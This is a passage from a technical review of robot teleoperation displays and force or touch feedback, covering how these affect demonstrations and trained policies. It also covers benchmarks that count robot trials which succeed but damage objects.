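Here f is again the focal length, and B is the distance between the cameras. In the earlier example, a hand is one metre away and a block is 15 cm behind it. With f = 600 and B = 6.3 cm, about the distance between human eyes, the hand shifts by 38 pixels and the block by 33. The viewer can perceive that five-pixel difference as depth. But the two cameras look from almost the same place, so a gripper that hides a cracked glass from one usually hides it from the other.

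A point cloud is a 3D picture made of coloured dots. Depth cameras measure the distance to each visible surface, and a program combines the measurements from all the cameras, putting a dot at each measured position. Someone wearing a headset can then lean over and look from an angle where there is no camera, though any surface that no camera recorded is still missing.

With a head-controlled camera, the operator looks around an obstacle by moving their head. The robot's motors lag behind, and the delay can cause motion sickness. *Vision in Action* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by showing the operator a point cloud from the robot's head camera. The headset redraws the cloud from the operator's new position within 7 milliseconds, and the physical camera catches up afterwards.

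### Four ways to show the same table

*A Multi-View 3D Telepresence System for XR Robot Teleoperation* (Dincer, Zaremski and colleagues, 2026) compared four displays in a study of 31 participants. Each participant wore a headset and moved one robot arm by hand while a second arm copied the motion. They put cups inside other cups behind cereal and sugar boxes, stacked T-shaped blocks, and placed a wire loop around a stand. They made four attempts at each task with each display, and an attempt failed if it took more than 120 seconds or they dropped an object.

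The first display showed video from three fixed cameras and a wrist camera on four floating screens. The second showed a point cloud from the fixed cameras, and the third added the wrist video to that cloud, next to the gripper. The fourth showed stereo video from above the second arm.

Success rates were high with every display, but the four screens produced the most failures and the slowest work. The point cloud with wrist video did best on both measures. The four screens also included the wrist video, along with the colour images from all the fixed cameras, but they lacked measured depth and a single scene that combined the views.

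They also lacked the point cloud's alignment with the participant's hand. The point cloud appeared directly over the arm the participant was holding. Dincer and colleagues think this alignment explains much of the advantage, but it matters only for steering, so a person judging a recording would not benefit from it.

A point cloud may also make damage hard to see. Some participants found its edges fuzzy, and the program removes isolated points and most of the table to keep the picture clear. A judge could miss a small spill and would still need ordinary video.

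### Extra views that get in the way

An extra view can block the main one. *CaFe-TeleVision* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a humanoid robot with a stereo camera at eye level and a camera on each wrist. One version of the display keeps both wrist videos on screen in fixed positions. The other shows a wrist video beside its gripper when the operator presses a button. The controls are otherwise the same. The table gives results for 24 participants on two tasks.

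| | Wrist views always on | Wrist views on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a ring: success | 95% | 98% |
| Inserting a ring: average time | 39.5 s | 33.9 s |
| Grasping fruit: success | 73% | 79% |
| Grasping fruit: average time | 80.8 s | 72.4 s |

The differences in time were not statistically significant. But participants rated the on-demand display significantly more usable, and they scored a display with no wrist views about 21 percent higher for usability than the always-on version.

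Three experts then tried six tasks. With the always-on views, they failed 4 of 90 trials, two while pouring tea and two while hanging a towel. These trials failed because the wrist videos covered part of the work area and slowed the experts down until time ran out. With views on demand, they never failed. Four failures are few, but their cause is clear enough to make the always-on views a bad choice for these tasks.

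When someone is judging a robot's behaviour, on-demand views help only if that person realises they need one. The evaluators who mistook a hovering hand for a grasp in 2017 would have had no reason to request another view. A judging screen could avoid this problem by showing the side view automatically whenever the gripper closes.

### Stereo, a wide view and a steady picture

Displays often combine several improvements, so it is hard to tell which one helps. In *SPOT*, Fang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) removed the improvements in their display one at a time. Their walking humanoid carries a pair of fisheye cameras, and the headset shows the images on a virtual hemisphere around the operator. The operator can look around without moving the robot, and the program rotates the picture to keep it steady when the robot turns.

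| Average completion time | Fetching two objects | Reaching a light switch |
|---|---|---|
| Full display | 9.8 s | 11.5 s |
| Without stereo | 14.0 s | 14.6 s |
| Without the wide view | 14.1 s | 17.1 s |
| Without stabilisation | 10.6 s | 18.4 s |

Without stereo, operators misjudged the distance between the gripper and the object and needed several tries. With a narrow view, they lost sight of one object while reaching for the other. Stabilisation mattered mainly for the light switch task, where the robot started with its back to the wall and had to turn around.

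In the main experiment, ten operators made 20 attempts at each of four tasks with each of three displays. They were fastest with the full display on all four tasks. Operators who watched the robot from outside lost track of its position after it turned, so they pressed the light switch in 8 percent of trials, compared with 100 percent for both first-person displays.

In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence*, Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues (2026) had 17 people guide a four-legged robot through a foam maze and photograph symbols on its walls. When participants drove with a joystick, controlling the camera with their head instead of the joystick cut the average time from 258 to 178 seconds and wall contacts from 6.1 to 2.8 per trial. With head control, they also switched between the robot's two cameras much less often.

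Part of this gain probably came from freeing the participants' hands. In the joystick version, they had to press a button to switch between driving the robot and turning the camera. When they drove by walking on a treadmill, which removed the need to switch, head control still saved more than a minute but barely changed the number of wall contacts (5.0 against 5.1). They photographed at least about 99 percent of the symbols in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show that head control helps people notice things.

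### Finding the view that settles the question

Extra cameras are less useful if nobody looks at the right view. In *INSPECT*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a program that chooses where a robot should look to check a claim about an assembly, such as that a gear sits fully in its slot. If the current image shows the gear but hides the gap underneath, the robot needs a view of the gap.

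The program learned from first-person recordings of people assembling parts. When a claim went from uncertain to settled, the recording showed which change of view had revealed the missing evidence. If the person had altered the assembly or turned the part in their hands, the researchers didn't use that change to teach camera movement, because a robot can't reproduce it by moving its camera.

In simplified form, the program scores each available view like this:

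score = sum of (need for each kind of evidence × expected gain) − 0.05 × movement

Each 45 degrees of sideways movement or 30 degrees of vertical movement lowers a view's score by 0.05. Suppose the only missing evidence is the gap under the gear, with a need of 0.8. A view 45 degrees to the side with an expected gain of 0.5 scores 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.35. A view 90 degrees to the side with an expected gain of 0.55 scores 0.8 × 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.34, so the program picks the nearer view. Another check rejects views that would reveal one necessary detail but hide another. The program chooses using only the current image and the known camera positions.

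Wen and colleagues tested a program that chooses views, using photographs of 22 gearbox assemblies with six starting views of each. Two people graded whether the selected image was enough to decide the claim. It was enough in 46 of 132 cases (34.8 percent) when the robot kept its starting view and in 55 (41.7 percent) when the program chose. Every assembly had at least one view that settled the claim, so the program could have done much better. The better views did not lead the system's automatic checker to any more correct decisions.

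In a second test, with recordings of angle-grinder assembly, the share of correct decisions rose from 50.6 to 54.3 percent of 1,068 trials. The program changed the view in 82 trials where the checker had been undecided. The checker then made 40 correct decisions and 29 wrong ones, and remained undecided in 13, so about two in five of the new decisions were wrong. When the claim is that a robot caused no damage, it might be better to leave such cases undecided and have a person inspect the object.

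The same approach could help people judge recorded robot trials. To help someone check whether the robot's forearm touched a glass, for example, a program could pick the camera that best shows the space between them. Choosing a view would be easier than in the assembly task because the program could examine every recorded image first, but it would also have to find the right moment in the video. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether their selected views help people label robot behaviour.

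### Discomfort, time and attention

Headsets limit how long people can work comfortably. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports that operators worked for an average of 62 minutes with an ordinary screen, 63 with a 3D screen and 19 with a headset before they felt discomfort, based on nine sessions per device. These averages exclude two unusually short sessions for the headset and two for the 3D screen. Including them lowers the averages to about 16 minutes for the headset and 54 for the 3D screen.

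A better-designed headset display can reduce the discomfort. In a separate test by Fang and colleagues, ten participants rated comfort on a five-point scale. The stabilised wide view scored 4.0, a conventional first-person view scored 1.4, and watching the robot from outside, without an immersive view, scored 4.8. Xiong and colleagues compared their point cloud with stereo video from the moving camera. Their eight first-time users reported less motion sickness with the point cloud but took slightly longer, and six of them preferred it to the video. Symptoms were also very mild in the maze experiment, but Zaman and colleagues had excluded people prone to motion sickness and gave participants regular breaks.

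Extra information also slows people down, as it did on the FARPLS labelling screen. At the FARPLS average of about 16 seconds per judgment, a person could make about 70 judgments in 19 minutes with a headset, or 230 in 62 minutes at a screen. This rough calculation combines two studies, but it suggests saving headsets for trials that are hard to judge on a screen.

Divided attention is probably a smaller problem for judges than for operators, because judges can pause and replay, while operators have to choose where to look as the robot moves. But watching four recordings of every trial one after another takes four times as long as watching one. Showing one main video and adding other angles only around grasps, releases and possible contacts would save time.

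### From a better display to a better policy

An operator can complete a task without noticing that the robot's elbow hit something, so a higher success rate doesn't show that people see collisions better. The best view for steering a robot may also be the wrong one for judging its behavior. Operators did worst at reaching the light switch when they watched from outside, but outside cameras helped the expert in TouchSafeBench find more collisions. The earlier comparison of virtual reality and video can't show which view is best for judging, because it had no correct answers to check people's judgments against.

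Better demonstrations don't necessarily produce better policies either. Fang and colleagues say they haven't tested how their display affects large-scale policy learning. Xiong and colleagues trained policies, but they varied the policy's cameras rather than the operator's display. Trained on the same demonstrations, a policy using only the moving head camera had a success rate averaging 45 percentage points higher over three tasks than one using a fixed chest camera and two wrist cameras. Adding the wrist cameras to the head camera lowered success by 18 points. The operators had worked from the head camera alone, so it already showed what they needed, and the researchers suspect that the wrist views, which were often blocked, mostly added noise.

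In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) studied how the operator's display affects the trained policy. In their simulation, novices used a five-fingered robot hand to put a mug in a box. The hand blocked much of the view, so two of the three displays replaced it with small markers at the fingertips and joints. One coloured all the markers, and the other only those on the thumb and index finger. The coloured markers brightened near the mug. Six people used each display for 100 trials apiece.

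The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations at a time from each group. One type of policy received a point cloud of the scene, including the full hand, along with the hand's position and joint angles. The other received the marker positions and two points on the mug. The last two columns show how often the policies succeeded within 20 seconds.

| Operator's display | Successful demonstrations | Policy given the scene | Policy given the markers |
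|---|---|---|---|
| Full hand | 320 of 600 | 48% | 56% |
| All markers coloured | 352 of 600 | 54% | 54% |
| Thumb and index finger coloured | 441 of 600 | 46% | 57% |

The display that helped novices most led to the weakest policy of one type and, by one point, the strongest of the other. An engineer choosing a display should therefore consider what the policy will receive as well as operators' success rates. But every policy trained on the same number of demonstrations, so the comparison leaves out the benefit of collecting 441 successes instead of 320 in the same number of trials.

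Only six people used each display, so differences between the groups may explain some of the results. A check on a physical robot had ten trials per policy, too few to settle the ranking. Yamaguchi and colleagues also counted a trial as successful once the mug was in the box, even if the hand had bumped something on the way, so the experiment can't show whether a clearer view leads to a safer policy.

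## Interfaces that show contact and force

Even a clear view of a gripper holding a glass doesn't show how hard the gripper is squeezing. Engineers can measure contact on the robot and send the measurements to the operator's hand or screen. In several experiments, this led to gentler demonstrations and better policies. Nearly all of this work helps people who steer robots, while people who compare clips or label trials still judge mostly from video.

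### Why a press looks the same at any force

Suppose a robot is wiping a whiteboard. Many arm controllers behave roughly like a spring. If the board stops the eraser short of its commanded position, the arm pushes harder the further away that position is:

force ≈ stiffness × (commanded depth − actual depth)

With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a target 2 mm behind the board's surface produces a force of 2 newtons (N), and a target 20 mm behind it produces 20 N, about the weight of two litres of water. The eraser rests on the surface in both cases, so cameras at every angle record almost the same picture. In *HapticWorld*, Peng, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts the torque in a robot's joints. They explain that they gave it the commanded positions because it couldn't have learned the torques from images and measured positions, which hardly change as the robot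 presses harder.

A camera can reveal force when something visibly bends. *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) describes a program that estimates force from close-up images of a gripper with flexible fingers. The program learns from force-sensor readings, but the robot doesn't need the sensor afterwards. *TouchAnnotator* (2026) estimates touch from ordinary first-person video, but its estimates are relative rather than in newtons, and they get worse when something blocks the view for long. Neither method would help much when a rigid forearm presses on a glass at the back of a cupboard.

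### Measuring contact and passing it on

One common tactile sensor is a soft gel pad with a tiny camera behind it. When the pad touches something, the gel deforms, and a program computes the shape of the contact from the image. Other tactile sensors are grids of small force-sensitive elements. A sensor at the wrist measures the total push and twist on the hand, and the torques in the arm's joints give a similar estimate without an extra sensor.

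Each method misses some contacts. A fingertip sensor can't detect a collision at the elbow, and a wrist sensor or joint-torque estimate gives only the total force, which is zero if two jars press on the hand from opposite sides with 8 N each. Brouwer, Citron and colleagues therefore used both tactile grids and joint torques in *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025). The grids could detect changes of about 0.5 N, compared with about 3.3 N for the joint-torque estimate.

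An interface can pass these measurements to a person through touch or sight. Motors in a control handle can push back when the robot meets resistance. A fingertip display can raise small bumps under the operator's finger where the robot's finger is touching something. A vibrating ring can buzz harder as the contact gets stronger. A warning on the screen is the simplest, but the operator has to be looking at it.

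### Switching off only the force

In *PACE*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled test of whether letting the operator feel contact forces improves what the robot learns. One operator taught a robot arm to insert a two-pin plug, using a handle that could reproduce those forces. The operator gave 162 demonstrations with force feedback on and 162 with it off, keeping the handle, workspace and task the same. The researchers trained two types of policy on each set. Both types received camera images and touch readings, whether or not the operator had felt the forces.

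| Successful insertions | Operator felt the force | Operator felt no force |
|---|---|---|
| PACE policy | 29 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Simpler policy with touch | 17 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The 27-point difference for the PACE policy has a 95 percent interval of roughly 8 to 45 points. The simpler policy improved by a similar amount, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one design.

The demonstrations were also gentler with force feedback. Peak contact force averaged 10.0 N, compared with 16.7 N without it, and varied much less between demonstrations (a standard deviation of 2.2 N against 7.1 N). The variance of the force within a demonstration fell from 12.7 to 4.8 N². A policy copying these demonstrations gets a more consistent example of how hard to push. Chen and colleagues report forces for the demonstrations but not for the policies trained on each set, so the comparison shows that the robot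 succeeded more often but doesn't show whether it also pushed more gently. With only one operator, it also can't show how much the benefit varies between people.

The most obvious case of a blocked view is a three-pin plug, whose pins disappear from sight in the last stage of alignment. The operator then has to tell by force whether the pins are entering the holes or pressing against the socket. Without force feedback, the operator succeeded in fewer than 30 percent of attempts on this task and on three others (a key, a USB plug and an Ethernet plug). This success rate was too low to collect enough good demonstrations, so the researchers compared policies only on the two-pin plug. That was probably one of the tasks where force feedback mattered least, so the comparison may understate the value of force feedback.

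The robot needs to sense contact too. Even when trained on the demonstrations with force feedback, a policy of the simpler type without touch readings succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials with the two-pin plug. When an operator reacts to a force that the robot can't sense, the reason for the action is missing from the recording, which is the problem described earlier.

An Ethernet plug has a springy latch, so rising force can mean that the plug is going in or that it has jammed. The PACE policy uses slow changes in the touch signal to recognise the stage of the task, and sudden changes to correct its next quarter-second of movement. Without these corrections, average success across the five plug and key tasks fell from 91 to 67 percent.

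Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison in a simulator learned from recordings of a physical robot. The operator steered a simulated arm by moving a real one, whose motors either reproduced the predicted torque or didn't. Policies trained on 50 demonstrations from each condition then attempted the tasks on a physical robot, with 20 trials per task.

| Successful trials out of 20 | Operator felt the torque | Operator felt no torque |
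|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 19 | 14 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 19 | 5 |
| Flipping a box | 16 | 6 |

Both sets of demonstrations included the predicted torques, so the difference came from what the operator felt. Part of that difference may be specific to the simulator. A real whiteboard stops the robot, but an operator who feels nothing can push far into a simulated one, where the program has no realistic data and its images become inaccurate. The simulator also updates only ten times a second, too slowly to reproduce a sharp knock, so it is better suited to teaching steady pressure than to warning an operator about a brief collision.

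### A warning for contacts outside the picture

A screen can also warn the operator about contacts that the camera doesn't show. Brouwer and colleagues had a robot reach into a cabinet shelf and use a suction cup to retrieve a red object from the back. Between 25 and 28 other objects stood in the way. The robot could hardly avoid touching them, so it had to push gently.

The demonstrator had no outside view of the shelf. The screen showed the image from the camera on the robot's hand, pictures of the forces on the tactile sensors on the hand's left and right sides, and a separate force warning. As the force rose to 80 percent of the limit, part of the warning panel went from black to white. Above that, it turned red. In one example, an object outside the camera's view pressed on the right side of the hand, and the right side of the panel turned red.

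To set the limits, the researchers drove the robot into a plastic cup and a cardboard tea box until the cup cracked or the cardboard buckled or tore, three times each. They averaged the highest forces and rounded up. The results were 26 N for the total force and 6 N for the strongest force at any one point on the tactile sensors. Multiplying by a reaction time of 0.8 seconds gives the limits they used:

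- **Total force:** 26 N × 0.8 s = 20.8 newton-seconds
- **Force at one point:** 6 N × 0.8 s = 4.8 newton-seconds

If a demonstration exceeded either limit, it ended and the demonstrator had to start again. These limits are fairly lenient, because some damage can occur below a limit based on the average force that caused damage, and the reaction time could let a short, hard knock pass.

The researchers trained four policies on the same 100 demonstrations. One received both kinds of force reading, two received one kind each, and one received neither. Each policy attempted the same 40 new arrangements of objects. The policy with both readings succeeded 80 percent more often than the one with neither, and each kind of reading alone also improved success significantly. Excessive force counted as failure, so the success rates partly reflect how gently each policy handled the objects. The policy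 without force readings failed to move away from a force above the limit 412 times, compared with 22 times for the policy with both.

Policies that lacked a reading the demonstrator had used also ran out of time more often. They sometimes pulled away from objects when there was no large force, or left without the target. Brouwer and colleagues suspect that these policies had learned coincidental patterns. Suppose the demonstrator moved right several times because of a warning on the left, and a yellow box was in the picture each time. A policy without force readings might learn to move right whenever a yellow box appears.

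In this experiment, touch readings clearly improved the trained policy. But every demonstration used the same screen, so the results don't show how much the tactile images and red warning helped the demonstrator.

### Feeling where the contact is

With a handle that pushes back, the operator can feel how hard the robot is pressing, but not which part of the robot's finger is touching the object. In *The Missing Touch*, Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026) added this information with a display of 32 small domes under the operator's fingertip, each either up or down. A gel sensor on the robot's finger detects the shape of the contact, and the display raises the matching domes.

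Participants couldn't see the robot's finger or the object. Twelve people tried to press one of two buttons 1 cm apart without pressing the other, and ten others rolled a peg forwards and back. They used the fingertip display in four settings: off, all domes rising together, each half rising separately, and each dome rising on its own. The control handle pushed back in every condition, so the experiment tested what the display added to ordinary force feedback.

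With individually controlled domes, people rolled the peg 33 percent faster on average than with the display off, and their movements were 28 percent closer to those they made with a bare finger. In the button task, the full display also worked better than no display, but it wasn't significantly better than the two halves. Some participants found the halves easier to interpret because a small button raised only a few individual domes.

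The display's benefit carried over to the trained policy. Kota and colleagues trained one policy on peg-rolling demonstrations given with the full display and another on demonstrations given with the display off, then ran each until it had succeeded 12 times. The first needed 13 attempts and the second 19. Chance could explain that difference of one failure against seven. The difference in speed is more convincing, because the policy trained on full-display demonstrations was 29 percent faster in successful trials, a statistically significant result. Both policies received images from the gel sensor and an outside camera, so they had information that was missing from the blindfolded comparison and from the operators' blocked view.

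Direction can matter as well. *HapCompass* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand-worn device that rotates a vibrating motor so the vibration feels like a pull in a particular direction. Two experts inserted a USB plug successfully in 59 of 60 trials with directional vibration, 56 with no vibration, and 52 with non-directional vibration. An extra signal may therefore be of little use if the operator can't tell how to respond to it.

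Tan and colleagues also trained two policies to insert a fragile wooden key, each from ten demonstrations. The policy trained on demonstrations with directional feedback to the operator succeeded in nine of ten trials, with an average peak force of 25 N. The other, trained on demonstrations with ordinary vibration from a handheld controller, succeeded in six, with an average peak of 66 N. This suggests that gentler handling in demonstrations can carry over to the policy. However, the two sets of demonstrations also used different hand-tracking methods, and each policy had only ten trials.

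### Eggs, potato chips and light bulbs

A sense of touch should help most with fragile objects. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied delayed interventions) tested vibrating rings on the operator's thumb and two fingers in *ViHaTeleop*. Nine people controlled a robot hand in six tasks, making five attempts per task with vibration and five without.

People successfully moved an egg into a bowl in 80 percent of attempts with vibration and 67 percent without. For a potato chip, the figures were 49 and 47 percent, a difference of one success in 45 attempts. Success also rose in the four simulated tasks, by 4 to 16 percentage points. None of the six differences was statistically significant, although it is mildly encouraging that all of them favored vibration.

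With vibration, participants' rating of how clearly they could tell when the hand touched something rose from 3.0 to 4.2 on a five-point scale with the physical robot, and from 2.8 to 4.7 in simulation. They stood beside the physical robot but watched the simulation from one fixed viewpoint, so vibration may help more when the view is poor. This remains a guess because the researchers didn't vary the view within a task. With the physical robot, participants also felt more confident in their grip, even though they did hardly any better with the potato chip.

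*ViHaTeleop* shows a possible benefit of vibration only for the operator. Zhu and colleagues compared policies with and without touch readings, but not policies trained on demonstrations with and without vibration. Touch readings raised the success rate from 10 to 27 percent on peg insertion and lowered it from 11 to 9 percent on putting two pieces of fruit in a basket.

The largest effect on a fragile object comes from a simulation. For *RUMI*, Avdiu, Bien and colleagues (2026) built a handheld copy of a common industrial gripper. When the robot's gripper touches an object, a small motor locks the handheld one. The operator can keep squeezing, and a sensor measures the squeeze and sends it to the robot as a force command. Operators used the device to pack a light bulb and a heavy transformer block into a box. The researchers counted a bulb as broken if the grip force exceeded 10 N.

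| | Average grip in demonstrations | Policy success over 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Bulb, with haptic feedback | 5.7 N | 94% |
| Bulb, without | 18.5 N | 0% |
| Block, with haptic feedback | 22.8 N | 97% |
| Block, without | 15.8 N | 99% |

With feedback, operators gripped the bulb gently and the block firmly, and the policy did the same. Without it, they judged the grip by eye and squeezed the bulb at nearly twice its breaking force. The policy trained on these demonstrations broke the bulb in every trial. Someone watching the bulb arrive in the box would have had little reason to reject them.

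The policy clearly benefited from the feedback when handling the bulb, but not the block, which the robot could carry with either grip. The controls also differed between the two conditions. With feedback, the operator set the force directly, while without it they set the gripper's width, which determined the force. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the better controls. A fairer test would keep the force control and switch off only the lock.

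As with camera displays, the best demonstrations don't always produce the best policy. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) compared ways of telling people whether a robot could reproduce their movements. Haptic feedback alone produced the most reproducible demonstrations, but in one of two tasks, the policy trained on them succeeded less often than policies trained on demonstrations given with visual feedback or with both kinds.

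### Force and touch for people who judge

These studies use contact and force information to improve demonstrations. Raters who give preference comparisons or success labels could use the same information, but hardly anyone has tried providing it. The exception is the FARPLS labelling screen, which could chart contact forces from a simulator. No published study appears to have shown raters touch data from a physical robot, or let them feel the forces in a trial before judging it.

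The closest attempt is *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026). After steering a robot, a person replays the video, feels the recorded forces through the control handle and adjusts their strength. The system creates these forces to guide the operator away from danger, so the person is judging the guidance and not the robot's behaviour. But the same equipment could let someone feel the contacts in a robot's trial before labelling it.

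In *PrioriTouch* (2025), people give feedback on how hard a robot arm presses against them. They feel the contact themselves, so they don't need a display. This suits a robot that helps someone wash or dress, but a person judging how firmly a robot grips a wine glass can't feel the force directly.

Other systems give touch readings directly to the program that computes the reward. *TaRL* (2026) learns a reward from tactile recordings of demonstrations, and adding it raised success at picking up a cube with a physical robot from 37 to 97 percent. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) combines a reward learned from preferences with a separate force penalty. Neither the preferences nor the penalty comes from a person: a vision-language model or a simple rule based on time supplies the preferences, and the penalty is:

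force penalty = −0.1 × min(1, force / 8)²

The penalty is 0.025 for a force of 4 N and 0.1 for a force of 8 N. It stops growing at 8 N, so it is also 0.1 for a force of 20 N. The penalty discourages firm contact, but it is the same for a firm push and a dangerous one.

When engineers know the safe limit, as with the 10 N bulb, a program can check it without human feedback. A person is more useful when the meaning of a force depends on the situation, as with the Ethernet latch. In those cases, an interface like FARPLS could show readings from a physical robot's sensors.

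Judges would also need to know what the numbers mean. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a screen that showed five volunteers the total reward of each clip as a guide for close decisions. When the higher-scoring clip looked clumsy, most of them chose the other one. They may have been right, since the number was only a guide. But a judge might also ignore "18 N" beside a smooth-looking grasp, unless the screen shows that the bulb breaks at 10 N.

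## Damage and collisions in trials that count as successes

Researchers run a policy many times, record contacts, forces and damage with instruments or a simulator, and count the successful trials in which the robot also did harm.

In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of controlling the grip of a physical robot that used two five-fingered hands to put boxes on a shelf. In ten trials, the fingers followed preset commands. In ten others, a program estimated the force on each finger and loosened any finger that pressed too hard. The robot placed all 20 boxes, but it damaged three with the preset grip and none with the force estimates. Success labels based only on placement would show no difference between the two methods. Ten trials per method are too few to establish how much the force estimates help.

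Larger studies use simulators, where a robot can break a wine glass repeatedly without real damage and a program can read every contact force.

### From a completion rate to a share of unsafe successes

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give each object, and the robot itself, a health score that starts at 100. Excessive force, heat, cold and liquid reduce it. For force, the loss at each simulation step is:

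damage = scale × max(0, load − threshold)

The load is a weighted sum of the force that acts along the object's acceleration, as in a knock, and the force that doesn't, as in a steady squeeze. For a wine glass, a knock has a weight of 1, the threshold is 15 and the scale is 100. A 16-newton knock does 100 × (16 − 15) = 100 points of damage and destroys the glass in one step. The same knock does no damage to a coffee cup, whose threshold is 150.

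The researchers tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, on eight household tasks without further training. It opened a microwave door in 92 percent of trials, but did so without damage in only 4 percent. The difference, 88 percent, is the share of all trials that were unsafe successes. Dividing by the completion rate gives the share of successes that were unsafe:

(92 − 4) / 92 = 96 percent

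Balaji and colleagues report 30 trials per task, but every rate in their table is a multiple of 4 percent, which fits 25 trials. If there were 25 trials, GR00T opened the door 23 times and caused damage in 22 of those times.

On average across the eight tasks, GR00T completed 60 percent of trials but completed only 11 percent of all trials safely, so about 82 percent of its successes involved damage. Results varied considerably by task. When moving an object from the counter into a microwave, GR00T succeeded in only 20 percent of trials, but none of those successes involved damage.

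### Three more benchmarks

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to two existing sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO for tabletops and RoboCasa-365 for kitchens, without changing the tasks or their success tests. The eight checks include limits of 200 N on contact force, 5 mm on the movement of an object the robot should leave alone, and 15 degrees on the tilt of a carried object. Each task uses only the checks that make sense for it, so the tilt limit doesn't apply when the robot has to put a wine bottle in a rack.

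For SafeStage, the set of tests with the bottle resting on the coffee can, Luo and colleagues instead designed each of the 97 tasks around a hazard. Each task has at least one safe way to reach the goal and at least one direct but unsafe way.

In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) studied robots that follow written directions through simulated buildings. In their benchmark, VLN-SAFE, a robot succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of its goal. A collision is a forward step that the simulator shortened because the full step would have taken the robot outside the space it can occupy.

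| Benchmark | Policies and trials | What counts as harm | Share of successes with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA-Bench | 24 policies, 22,500 trials | Breaking any limit that applies to the task | About 20% on tabletops, 46% in kitchens |
| SafeStage | 4 policies, 11,640 trials with ordinary instructions | Violating the task's own safety requirement | 71% |
| OopsieVerse | GR00T, 8 tasks with 25 or 30 trials each | Any loss of health | 82% |
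| VLN-SAFE | 6 policies, 11,034 trials on the main set of routes | Any shortened forward step | 39–57%, depending on the policy |

These figures come from different tasks and definitions, so they don't show which robots are safest. SafeStage's figure is probably high partly because its tasks encourage unsafe shortcuts. The robots completed 33.74 percent of trials, 9.84 percent safely and 23.90 percent unsafely. Adding a general request to work safely barely changed the results. Describing the specific hazard lowered the success rate to 22 percent, and 73 percent of those successes were still unsafe.

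SafeVLA-Bench better shows what happens on ordinary test tasks. The fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90 percent still broke a limit in 18 to 28 percent of all trials. Among five kitchen policies tested from the same starting situations, success rates ranged from 43 to 82 percent, but the unsafe share of successes stayed between 45 and 48 percent, so the more successful policies produced more unsafe successes. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of all nine kitchen policies but ranked sixth for safety.

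Success labels carry some information about safety. Across 18,000 trials, policies broke a limit in 58 percent of failures and 22 percent of successes. A robot that learns to fail less may therefore do less harm. But once nearly every trial succeeds, the labels can't help the robot improve further.

### Preferences between two successful trials

Fan and colleagues tested whether a policy in that position could still learn to be safer. They used π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model that already succeeded in 99.5 percent of test trials on one set of tabletop tasks. They ran it eight times from each of 200 starting positions. It completed the task in 1,577 of the 1,600 trials, and 202 of those successes broke a safety limit, almost always because the robot moved another object by more than 5 mm.

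The researchers then made 607 pairs of successful trials. Both trials in a pair began from the same position, but only one was safe. They trained the policy to prefer the safe one using a version of direct preference optimization. For each pair, the program minimises:

loss = −log σ(β × gap) + λ × error on the safe trial

Here σ is the logistic function from the preference formula. The error measures how poorly the policy reproduces a trial's actions. The gap is the growth in error on the unsafe trial since training began, minus the growth on the safe trial. At the start the gap is zero, so σ is 50 percent. With the researchers' β of 200, a gap of just 0.01 raises σ to 88 percent. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the policy close to the safe trial's actions.

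The table compares this with ordinary imitation on the same 200 test trials.

| Further training | Success | Trials without a violation | Unsafe successes, as a share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 85.0% | 14.5% |
| Copying successes chosen at random | 99.0% | 84.0% | 15.5% |
| Copying safe successes chosen at random | 99.0% | 86.0% | 14.0% |
| Preferring safe successes (average of three runs) | 98.7% | 90.8% | 8.2% |

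Success labels can't produce this improvement, because both trials in every pair get the same label. The preferences also worked better than copying safe trials, probably because they include unsafe trials as examples of what to avoid. Unsafe successes fell from 29 to 11, 16 and 22 in the three runs.

The training preferences and the test scores came from the same safety rules, so the experiment shows that the policy learned those rules, not that it became safer in other ways. The method also needs a safe success to compare with each unsafe one. For 32 of the 202 unsafe successes, the robot never completed the task safely from the same starting position. No policy safely completed one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter.

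A simulator supplied these preferences by measuring the position of every object, but a person would have to notice the difference by eye. With the camera in the earlier depth example, a sideways shift of 5 mm at a distance of one metre covers 600 × 0.005 / 1 = 3 pixels. A rater who compared the first and last frames might see that shift, but one watching a bowl reach a plate could easily miss it, and nobody could see it if the bowl blocked the view.

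But many of the shifts were larger. Across the tabletop tasks, raising the limit from 5 to 10 mm lowered the unsafe share of successes from 19.6 to 17.4 percent, and raising it to 50 mm lowered the share to 13.1 percent. About two thirds of the total drop came from shifts of more than 1 cm, which a rater looking for them would have a fair chance of seeing.

### How much the result depends on the definition

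The force limit affects the results even more. Fan and colleagues scored the same trials again with different limits.

| Limits | Unsafe share of tabletop successes | Unsafe share of kitchen successes |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit of 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force limit of 200 N (standard) | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force limit of 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| All main limits relaxed | 2.4% | 19.0% |

The limits in the last row are 500 N of force, 50 mm of movement and 30 degrees of tilt. Moderate changes to the limits affected these percentages more than they affected the ranking of policies, so the benchmark is better for comparing policies than for estimating how often robots do harm.

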